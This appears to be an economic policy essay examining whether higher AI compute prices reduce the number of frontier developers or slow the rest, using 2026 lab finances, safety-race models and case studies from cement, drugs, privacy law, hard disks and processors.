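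AMI Labs raised €890 million in its first funding round in 2026. The lab had not released a model, so investors were presumably paying for the reputation of its founder, Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist. The sum is close to the cost of the hardware for GPT-4 but only about a fortieth of the price of a leading training system in 2026. AMI is working on "world models", which learn from the physical world as well as from text. A newcomer could reach the frontier for less than the current leaders pay if that approach succeeds, but if it fails, AMI's entry will be little evidence of whether another company can afford to compete with Claude or GPT.

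Meta is the clearest example that money alone doesn't keep a developer at the frontier. At the end of 2025 it owned about 10% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, yet its models were in the second tier. Epoch AI reports that Meta used many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. In late 2025, it made frontier AI a much higher priority, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. In August 2026, Axios reported that Meta had returned to the top ranks, and the company released its Muse Wonder models in October. Talent and priorities probably explain both its decline and its return better than the price of training does, although few other companies could have afforded to recover in the same way.

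The forecast in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* provides a rough test of how much cost matters. It expected only Google and OpenAI to be sure of having enough compute for frontier training in 2026. It considered Anthropic, Meta and xAI plausible contenders, but doubted, for example, whether xAI could raise another $30–35 billion in time. It saw no others as likely. All five companies remained at or near the frontier through 2026, and no other American company joined them. The forecast was right about how hard it would be to enter, but perhaps too pessimistic about whether the existing companies could find the money to stay.

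### Who has the chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the top five labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had about 10–15%. If the leading labs had nearly all the compute, a newcomer would struggle to enter even with plenty of money.

How close the estimate is to the threshold depends on how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but many were not yet running. The five labs had a combined 6.1 million, by Epoch AI's newer figures. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use, and the labs' share would be 38%. If it takes six months, 12 million were in use, and their share would be about 51%.

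Companies that own AI chips don't necessarily use them for frontier AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of Google's share. Google rented much of the rest to cloud customers or used it for other products. Smaller language-model companies, scientists and makers of video generators also used AI chips. A newcomer could in principle outbid some of these users, but it would still need to assemble enough chips in well-connected data centres.

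This opportunity may shrink. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A newcomer would then have to outbid them or wait for new chips, and the leaders' own growth would depend on how fast factories could make more.

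### A bust that favours the largest firms

The field could also thin if investors stopped funding AI developers. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) explains that "Big AI" is what large technology companies hope to become by carrying their existing market power into AI.

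No such bust had happened by early December 2026. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's building programme in August and concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. In June, it had found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their incoming cash by the end of the year. They would then depend more on lenders and investors, and would be hurt more if those backers lost confidence.

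If demand for AI collapsed, chips would probably become cheaper to rent, but labs without revenue could still fail because nobody would fund them. The number of developers would then fall even as costs fell. Anyone who looked only at the number of developers might blame high training costs for exits caused by a shortage of capital.

### Telling cost apart from other causes

The history so far doesn't isolate the effect of cost, because the reward for success rose at the same time. In Sutton's theory, a market and its cost of entry can grow together without forcing any firm out. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. On Epoch AI's trend, training costs take about a year to grow by the same factor. Frontier training was therefore becoming more affordable for Anthropic while becoming less affordable for a lab with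 few customers. A useful test would compare each developer's costs with its revenue and funding.

The order of events could help separate cost from talent as causes. If cost is the cause, a lab should first cut its experiments or fail to raise money, and then lose its best researchers. If talent is the cause, the researchers should leave while the lab still has money, and investors should lose interest later. Inflection's staff left only nine months after it raised $1.3 billion, which points towards talent. But that sum was already small compared with the cost of the next training system, and the researchers may have left because they could see this.

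Most of the researchers who left Inflection moved to a company with far more compute, as one would expect if Inflection couldn't afford enough. LeCun moved to a company with far less when he left Meta to start AMI Labs, which suggests that disagreement about research can matter more than access to chips, at least for a scientist famous enough to attract investors.

A sudden cost increase that affected some labs more than others would provide a stronger test. When chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, labs with long contracts had some protection, while labs that rented by the month had almost none. If higher costs push labs out of the field, labs with short contracts should have been more likely to shrink, merge or stop training large models than labs with longer contracts but similar models, revenue and funding. Checking this would require contract terms that few developers publish.

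American export controls come closer to such a test, because they made advanced chips harder to get for Chinese developers but not for American ones. Chinese organisations still released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, against 68 from American organisations. This is some evidence that more expensive compute doesn't quickly drive developers out, although Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad and remained some months behind the leaders. A licence fee imposed on every developer from the same date would be easier to study, but no country has yet charged one large enough to make a lab like MiniMax leave the field.

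## Whether dearer compute slows the developers that remain

A developer that survives a rise in the price of compute may still slow down, because it can afford fewer experiments. How much it slows depends on how much research speeds up with extra compute, and on what else the developer is willing to give up to keep running experiments.

### From price to pace

Suppose a lab has a fixed budget for compute and the price rises by 30%, about as much as chip rents rose in early 2026. The same money now buys 1/1.3, or 77%, of the compute, a cut of 23%. If the pace of research grows with compute raised to a power ε, then

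new pace / old pace = (new price / old price)^(−ε).

With ε = 0.5, the square-root rule that Gan's race model used, the pace falls by 12%.

Estimates of ε differ. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This makes ε 0.45, so the same price rise slows software progress by 11%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tries values of ε from 0.3 to 1, for which the slowdown is 8% to 23%.

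Tadepalli's formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but AI models now do part of the research labour, and they run on chips. If they did all of that labour, a fixed budget would buy 23% less labour and 23% less compute, and the pace of research would fall by 23%. Automating research therefore makes its pace more sensitive to chip prices.

A growing lab soon regains the lost compute. If it had planned to increase its compute 2.5-fold a year and keeps to its planned budget, it is back at its old level after ln 1.3/ln 2.5 = 0.29 years, or about three and a half months. But its compute stays three and a half months behind the original plan, and its pace stays 12% below what it would have been. Research that would have taken a year takes 13.3 months. Longer projects are delayed more, but never by more than three and a half months.

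Gan's new paper includes a similar calculation for the 18-month takeoff period, again with compute doubling every six months. Halving the compute for capabilities research delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Doubling the price at a fixed budget has the same effect as halving the compute, and by the same formula a 30% price rise delays it by 1.5 months.

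### Paying more, serving less or wasting less

In the simple contest model, a firm spends the same on research whatever compute costs, so a higher price reduces research effort without driving any firm out. But real developers can raise their budgets. If the price of compute rose 30%, a lab that spent 15% more on it would slow by only 6%, and a lab that spent 30% more would not slow at all.

Whether all the leaders can do this at once depends on why the price rose. If the cause is a tax, each of them can pay it and buy as many chips as before. In a shortage, extra money mostly changes who gets the chips and pushes the price up further. The leaders could still keep their pace by outbidding others, since the top five labs probably held less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller labs, universities and other users of AI chips would then get fewer chips.

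A lab could also protect its research by using less compute to serve customers. In Gan's baseline, research takes 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. If total compute falls by 23% and the lab keeps research and safety compute unchanged, compute for customers falls by about half.

Anthropic has less room to do this. According to Gan's reading of its accounts, serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The other 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If Anthropic bought 23% less compute and left those other uses untouched, it would have to cut the compute for paying customers by about 85%. It would presumably restrict free users first, but the accounts don't separate spending on them from spending on research.

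The revenue lost would depend on how much more customers would pay for a scarcer service. Gan cites estimates that a 1% rise in the price of AI output reduces short-run demand by just over 1%. If the drop were exactly 1%, a developer could sell half as much at twice the price and protect its research without losing revenue. But demand could fall further in the long run, as customers have more time to adapt, and if only one developer doubled its prices, it would lose customers to its rivals.

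Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips developers need. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a 30% rise in compute prices in about three months. The study's 90% range for the halving time is two to 22 months, so the offset could take anywhere from about three weeks to eight months.

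But most of that progress would have happened anyway. The price rise is offset only by savings that a lab finds because chips have become more expensive, so the lab would need 30% on top of its usual improvement. Better data might provide some of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. However, their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in California's law, and the balance may be different at the frontier.

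Some efficient methods also work best in very large training runs, which a lab short of compute can't carry out. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If its benefit grew smoothly between those sizes, a run with 23% less compute, which is what a fixed budget would buy after a 30% price rise, would lose only 3% of the efficiency. A run with a tenth of the compute would lose 23%. This obstacle matters little for a 30% price rise but a good deal for a tenfold one.

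### Dearer compute and safety

A lab that buys less compute may do less safety research as well as less capabilities research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this choice. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. These produce

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is the performance of the developer's AI, and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 19 to 1 mean a 95% chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. α and β measure how strongly extra compute improves the results.

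The remaining number, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When performance rises by 1%, the odds of safety fall by about θ% unless the developer does more safety work. θ can be negative if only safe products perform well, which may be true of driverless cars.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1, but if a disaster happens, the prize is canceled and every developer loses d. In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one.

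Substituting the first formula into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). A reduction in compute therefore improves safety if θβ is greater than α, because the fall in performance helps more than the loss of safety research hurts. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition holds when two identical rivals each choose their best response to the other. A higher price makes them safer if and only if

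θ > α/β.

When α and β are both 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose each of two developers has a 95% chance of not causing a disaster, and each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. The formulas then give these chances that neither causes a disaster.

| θ | At the original price | After a 30% rise | After a fourfold rise |
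|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.3% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

At θ = 1, both developers spend the same amount after a price rise as before it. A 30% rise therefore cuts the compute they put to each use by 23% and performance by 12%, as in the fixed-budget calculation, and leaves safety unchanged. At the other values of θ, a 30% rise changes safety by less than half a percentage point, so it affects pace much more noticeably than danger.

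Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. They cite evidence that models' helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as the models grow, which suggests that α and β are close and the threshold is near 1. In that case, more expensive compute would make equal rivals safer only if doubling performance with the same amount of safety work more than halved the odds of safety.

#### When developers pay different prices

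Some developers own their chips or have long contracts, so a general price rise can work like a subsidy to whichever is best protected. Jensen and colleagues studied such cost differences by letting one of two developers pay less.

A large enough subsidy to one developer brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because its rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it leaves the rival in the race and pays for more performance. The result for large subsidies assumes that a disaster hurts the developers and that the prize doesn't grow with performance. A developer that wanted a more capable AI for its own sake might keep increasing performance even without competition.

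If one developer is better at improving performance, the safer choice of which to subsidise depends on θ. When θ is low and each developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is safer, because a wider gap would make the weaker developer take less care over safety. At higher values of θ, it is safer to subsidise the stronger one, since a larger lead reduces its pressure to hurry. At very high values, a moderate subsidy to either is harmful.

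Helping the more cautious developer works reliably only in some cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the other does, subsidising the one that expects safety to be hard is the better choice. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy can backfire by making the less cautious developer take less care over safety to keep up. When both can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that helping the cautious one is better.

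No developer can enter or leave in this model, so it can't show what happens when a price rise closes a lab like MiniMax. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that each claim held, but they didn't prove their claims in general.

### How the leaders responded in 2026

Anthropic's accounts show a leading developer paying high prices to keep expanding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Short-term computing contracts cost it about $5 billion that quarter, roughly half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic kept releasing frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*.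 Its six-week training delay came later, as part of Amodei's plan for pacing.

Anthropic was also buying more compute in the third quarter to serve more customers, so the quarter doesn't isolate the effect of price. Its choice shows that it was willing to accept an operating loss to get extra capacity at a premium, but not at what price it would have stopped buying.

OpenAI seems to have sped up in the same year. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

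Growth in the supply of chips had slowed by then. Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip rents were also rising when OpenAI's trend broke, but higher prices didn't stop the company from making better base models.

But the faster progress may have come from using more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then solved its technical problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and caught up by training on chips it could have used earlier. A company with such a backlog could speed up despite higher prices, but only until it used up the backlog.

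The size of the jump is uncertain too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on December 5 that two broader capability indices showed no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

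Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Developers could therefore get around a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. They can't avoid a higher chip price this way, because both stages need chips.

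Anthropic is a second case of faster progress. 杨 reports that METR, which had access to the company's internal data until late October, estimated that its index of capability was growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If more expensive chips had slowed Anthropic by 12%, it would be hard to tell from this estimate, because the figure without that slowdown would have been about 2.2, well within the interval.

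Researchers disagree about how far this acceleration depended on compute. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. By Tadepalli's estimate, allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half and strengthens the case for rules that restrict research compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks more research labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck, though it could become one later.

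In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Public evidence can't show which case is closer to what happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How large a rise would bind

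Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of about $9.9 billion and its reserves of $146.6 billion give a rough idea of how much compute prices would have to rise to force a leading developer to slow down. Suppose that, without a price rise, Anthropic's compute spending would grow 2.5-fold a year and its revenue would cover its costs. It could then use its reserves to pay the extra cost if prices did rise.

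| New price | Loss of pace at the planned budget | Time to regain the lost compute | Extra cost per quarter at first | How long reserves would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12% | 3.4 months | $3.0 billion | 2.7 years |
| 2 times | 29% | 9 months | $9.9 billion | 1.6 years |
| 4 times | 50% | 18 months | $30 billion | 10 months |
| 10 times | 68% | 30 months | $89 billion | 4 months |

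Anthropic could therefore afford a 30% rise for years. If the price doubled, the extra cost would equal 58% of its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. It could keep its pace for a while but would soon need to charge customers more or raise more money from investors. At four times the price, the extra cost alone would exceed its revenue. A lasting rise would probably start to constrain Anthropic between those two levels, or earlier if investors lost confidence.

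The table applies the higher price to all of Anthropic's compute at once. If long-term contracts fixed the price of half of that compute, doubling rental prices would at first raise the bill by only 50%.

A one-time rise in the price of compute, even a very large one, slows a growing lab only for a time. The price would have to rise 2.5-fold every year to keep the lab's compute from growing at all, and even then better algorithms would let the lab do more with the same chips.

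## What happened when costs rose in other industries

Governments have imposed costs on other industries large enough to help show which firms lose and whether the rest slow down. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs worked, and in 1990 it made opening a cement plant more expensive. The European Union began enforcing a strict data protection law in 2018. The number of companies making hard disks, computer processors and advanced chips fell to a few for other reasons, and their records help show whether an industry with few firms innovates more slowly.

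None of these industries is a close match for frontier AI, and the differences affect how far the results carry over.

| Industry | Source of higher costs | Prize for success | Speed of imitation | Foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | Rules, mainly for new plants | Steady local markets | Little to imitate, since all cement meets one standard | Importers, who face high transport costs |
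| Prescription drugs | Rules for each new drug | Large, with patent protection | Slow until the patent expires | Must follow the same rules to sell in America |
| Web technology | Rules on personal data | Growing | Fast for simple services | Must follow the same rules to serve Europeans |
| Hard disks | Research, then falling demand | Growing, then shrinking | Fairly fast | All makers compete worldwide |
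| PC processors | Research and factories | Growing | One close follower | Few |
| Advanced chip making | Research and factories | Growing | Several years | A few, often with state support |
| Frontier AI | Mostly the developers' own expansion | Growing very fast | Several months | Chinese developers, partly beyond the reach of American rules |

### Cement makers that never arrived

Cement, the powder that binds concrete, is expensive to transport, so most buyers depend on a few nearby plants. The typical American regional market has four producers. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act raised the cost of entering these markets much more than the cost of staying in them. Existing plants had to obtain permits, which the industry expected to cost $5–10 million each. A company that built a new plant also had to pay roughly another $5–10 million for environmental studies and tests. The law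 also called for new emission limits, but regulators took 12 years to settle them, so the cost of making a ton of cement hardly changed.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, used data on 27 regional markets from 1980 to the late 1990s. Companies don't publish what it costs them to enter a market, so Ryan inferred these costs from their behaviour. Ryan first measured how often firms entered, left or expanded, depending on their own and their rivals' capacity, then looked for the costs that would have made those decisions the most profitable. Finally, Ryan simulated a typical market with the entry costs from before 1990 and with those from after.

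The average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, and no other cost changed in a way that mattered. There were 15 entries before 1990 and four after. Ryan's main simulation covered 200 years of a market that started with two firms and two potential newcomers. The higher entry cost reduced the number of years with four firms by 40%, from 132 to 78, lowered the average number of firms from about 3.6 to 3.3, and raised the price of cement by about 2%.

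The largest incumbent's profits rose by 6%, or $33 million, several times the cost of a permit. But when Ryan simulated a market that had no firms at the start, the higher entry cost reduced every firm's profits, because each had to pay it and still compete for a place in the market. The higher entry cost therefore benefited only firms that were already in the market.

The rules kept new firms from entering but didn't drive existing producers out. There were 51 exits before 1990 and only six after, and the industry had a net loss of 36 producers before the rules and two after them. Anyone who judged the rules by those net losses would have concluded that they helped small firms survive, because firms that never entered aren't counted. A count of AI developers would miss such firms too.

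Ryan estimates the cost increase at about $40 million, at least twice what the industry expected the permits and tests to cost together. Ryan infers costs from the fall in entry, so anything else that discouraged newcomers after 1990 would also raise the estimate. Weak demand could have contributed, but a barrier to new plants fits the later data better. Cement consumption fell by 11% in 1991, but by 1998 Americans were using 28% more cement than in 1990, while domestic capacity had grown by less than 5% and imports had nearly doubled. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since the 40% fall has a standard error of 21 percentage points.

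A similar rule for AI data centres would be harder on the leading developers than it was on established cement makers. A cement maker leaves its capacity unchanged in most years, but OpenAI and Anthropic constantly need new sites and would pay the charge for each one. The charge would also have to be far larger. If a leading training system costs $35–45 billion, as forecast for 2026, a rule would have to add $8–10 billion to raise the cost of entry by 22%. The $100 million licence imagined earlier would add less than 1% in its first year.

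### New drugs after 1962

The drug industry is a better guide to research, because its firms compete by inventing things. Until 1962, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could block a new drug only if its maker hadn't shown that it was safe, and it had to decide within a fixed time. Then thousands of babies in other countries were born with deformities after their mothers took the sedative thalidomide. Congress responded by requiring proof of effectiveness as well as safety, removing the deadline, and giving the FDA control over tests on people. The average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to about 27 months by the late 1960s.

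*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) uses the number of new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before, as its main measure. American companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, which grows with spending on doctors and the number of prescriptions. Each year they close part of the gap between that number and the drugs they already have:

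new drugs = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already available).

Data from 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about 0.67, so companies that wanted 30 more drugs would introduce 20 more in the first year. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, almost exactly the earlier average. Peltzman therefore blamed the new rules for the whole fall in new drugs.

#### The dispute over the cause

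Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that this method counts as regulation everything that the equation leaves out. They listed four other explanations that people had offered:

- The number of important new drugs had not fallen, only the number of marginal ones.
- Researchers had already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s.
- Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law required.
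- Scientists had developed better and more expensive safety tests, which companies would have used anyway.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that only marginal drugs disappeared. Peltzman counted the drugs that, according to the American Medical Association's assessments, might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper drug. Their share fell from 20% (16 of 80 drugs) in 1960 to 1962 to 10% (nine of 94) in 1964 to 1970. If the rules had stopped all of these doubtful drugs and no others, the number of new drugs would have fallen by about 20%, but it fell by 61%.

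The other three explanations should apply in any country with a modern drug industry, so Grabowski and colleagues used Britain for comparison. British regulators began to review safety before sale in 1963, but they didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. British companies also knew what American ones knew, and thalidomide had been on sale in Britain.

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to a little over a third in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules account for what is left over:

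5.94 / 2.83 = 2.1.

In other words, the rules roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, and other causes nearly tripled it. Using more careful statistical methods, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the rules multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total rise.

This estimate may be too low. Britain's own safety reviews may have slowed its industry, and the American rules could have raised costs for British companies, which also wanted to sell in America. But the comparison has only two years of British data from before the law, and the number of new American drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman's equation attributes that drop to changes in demand, but the drop shows how much the number could fall without any new rule.

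#### Which companies slowed down

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) examined large and small companies separately, again using Britain as the comparison. The rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American firms. The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently benefited overall because the sales they gained from reduced competition outweighed their research losses. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon) likewise found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

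This is close to what people expect when they say that higher costs remove small labs and spare the leaders, except that the leaders' research slowed too. They were richer than they would have been without the rules, but they got fewer new drugs for each dollar they spent. The slowdown was hard to see from spending alone, since the industry's research budget kept growing while the number of new drugs fell.

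The rules also seem to have changed which drugs companies developed. A company had to pay for proof of effectiveness however few patients needed the drug, so drugs for small markets became less attractive. According to Peltzman, the drug categories in which important new products appeared accounted for an average of 3.5% of all prescriptions after 1962, compared with 1.8% before. If a rule required expensive tests for each AI model, developers might similarly release fewer, more general models and drop specialised ones. That would not necessarily slow progress in the best models.

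The comparison with drugs is less reassuring for leading AI developers because drug companies had patents. A drug company that waited an extra 20 months for approval lost part of its patent's life, but no competitor could legally copy the drug in the meantime. AI developers have no such protection, and their followers are usually three to ten months behind. If a country delayed only its own developers' models by 20 months, followers elsewhere would have time to overtake them. American drug rules avoided this problem in the American market because they applied to every company that sold there, including foreign ones. American companies could still sell elsewhere, and Grabowski and colleagues note that these companies introduced a growing share of their discoveries first, or only, in Britain.

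In 2017, by contrast, the United States made it easier for companies to sell generic drugs, which are copies of older ones. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that significantly more companies entered the market and prices fell. Its model of the industry implies that easier copying also discouraged innovation, but that buyers gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation. An AI rule that exempted fast followers could likewise keep more companies in the market while making the next frontier model a little less profitable to build.

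### Web companies after Europe's privacy law

A regulation can also concentrate a market by changing what customers do. Most websites use outside companies, called web technology vendors, to show advertisements, count visitors or host videos. These vendors often collect personal data. The European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The regulation made websites responsible for this data and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

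*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites before and after enforcement of the EU's GDPR began in May 2018. Software visited each site 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors the site contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before enforcement and about 15% fewer a week later. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, especially Google and Facebook, so the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, rose by 17% for vendors, about as much as when a market of seven equal firms becomes one of six.

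The effect didn't last, except in advertising. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall level of concentration had returned to where they started.

| Change since just before enforcement | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | −15% | About zero |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | About zero |
| Advertising vendors per site | −24% | −6% |
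| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Weak enforcement probably explains much of the recovery. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had little reason to stay cautious. The effect persisted in advertising, the part of the industry that regulators criticised most. But websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, with growth of about 6% in the year before enforcement, so some of the recovery may be growth that would have happened anyway. In that case, the law still left vendors with less business than they would otherwise have had. Many sites outside Europe also changed their practices, which left Johnson and colleagues with no unaffected group for comparison, so they trust the result after one week more than the later ones.

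Websites chose the large vendors, perhaps because these vendors offered better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. The vendors' greater ability to afford lawyers doesn't explain their gains. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which also suggests that the sites' choices, not their visitors', were responsible. Something similar could happen in AI if companies became liable for harm done by the models they use. A hospital or bank might then choose Claude or GPT over a model from a little-known lab, which would lose customers even if the law cost it nothing directly.

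A website can restore a vendor by adding a few lines of code, so a brief scare did little permanent damage. An AI lab that lost its income for six months might lose its researchers and its claim on scarce chips, and relaxing the law later wouldn't bring them back. The privacy law also created business for some vendors. The number of sites using privacy-compliance services more than doubled, and stricter AI rules would presumably create work for auditors and testing firms.

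### From a dozen hard disk makers to three

The studies of cement, drugs and web technology show who loses when costs rise, but they don't isolate how the number of firms affects the pace of innovation. The hard disk industry offers a long record of that effect. About a dozen companies made hard disks in the mid-1990s. By 2016, after a series of mergers, only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba remained.

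*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) fits a model of the industry to data from 1996 to 2016. In each period of the model, one randomly selected firm can invest in better technology, try to buy a rival, leave the industry or do nothing. The firm compares the future profits it expects from each choice. In the model, innovation and the number of firms can therefore affect each other.

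Igami and Uetake found that a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of competing firms grows from one to about three, but changes little beyond that. The exact pattern depends on the year and on how advanced the firm is. They concluded that competition authorities had been about right to allow mergers until only three firms were left and to block them after that.

If this held for AI, a fall from five developers to three would leave each remaining developer's effort roughly unchanged, but total effort would still drop because there would be fewer developers. A fall to one would also greatly reduce the remaining developer's effort.

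The amount of data that fits on a given area of disk grew much more slowly after about 2010, and the number of disk makers fell from five to three in 2011 and 2012. But progress would probably have slowed even with five makers, because the established recording method was approaching its physical limits and customers were switching to flash memory, which reduced the reward for making better disks.

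The comparison calls for caution mainly because the hard disk market was shrinking. Hard disk makers merged partly because they expected demand to fall, and the chance of selling to a rival made it less risky to keep investing. Igami and Uetake warn that strict merger rules can weaken firms in a shrinking industry by removing this option. The frontier AI market is growing fast, although Inflection and Adept show that selling to a larger company is already a common way for a lab to leave it.

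### Intel with and without AMD

For decades, Intel and AMD made nearly all the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, asked how Intel would have behaved without AMD. They used data on prices, processor performance and computer ownership from 1993 to 2004 to estimate a model in which both firms choose prices and research spending, and customers decide when to replace their computers.

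The answer was that processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, so an advance that took a year would have come about two weeks sooner. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because Intel would have charged much higher prices.

The result depends on processors being durable. Once most people own a computer, even a monopolist has to compete with the machines it has already sold, and it can persuade customers to buy again only by offering something better. It can also charge more for the improvement than a firm with rivals could, which increases its reward for innovating.

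AI companies rent out their models instead of selling them. A developer with no rivals could keep collecting subscriptions for the model it already had, so it would face less of this pressure. But cheap open-weight models might have the same kind of effect as old computers. That would fit Goldstein and Salib's view that close followers force a leader to keep improving.

Later events fit the result less well. AMD fell far behind after the period that Goettler and Gordon studied, and for about a decade Intel's mainstream desktop processors had at most four cores, the units that do the computing. AMD released eight-core desktop chips in early 2017, and Intel added six-core chips to its mainstream line before the end of the year. Intel seems to have slowed down while AMD was weak and sped up when AMD recovered. But Intel also had serious manufacturing problems at the time, so competition may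 not be the whole explanation.

### The last three at the leading edge of chip making

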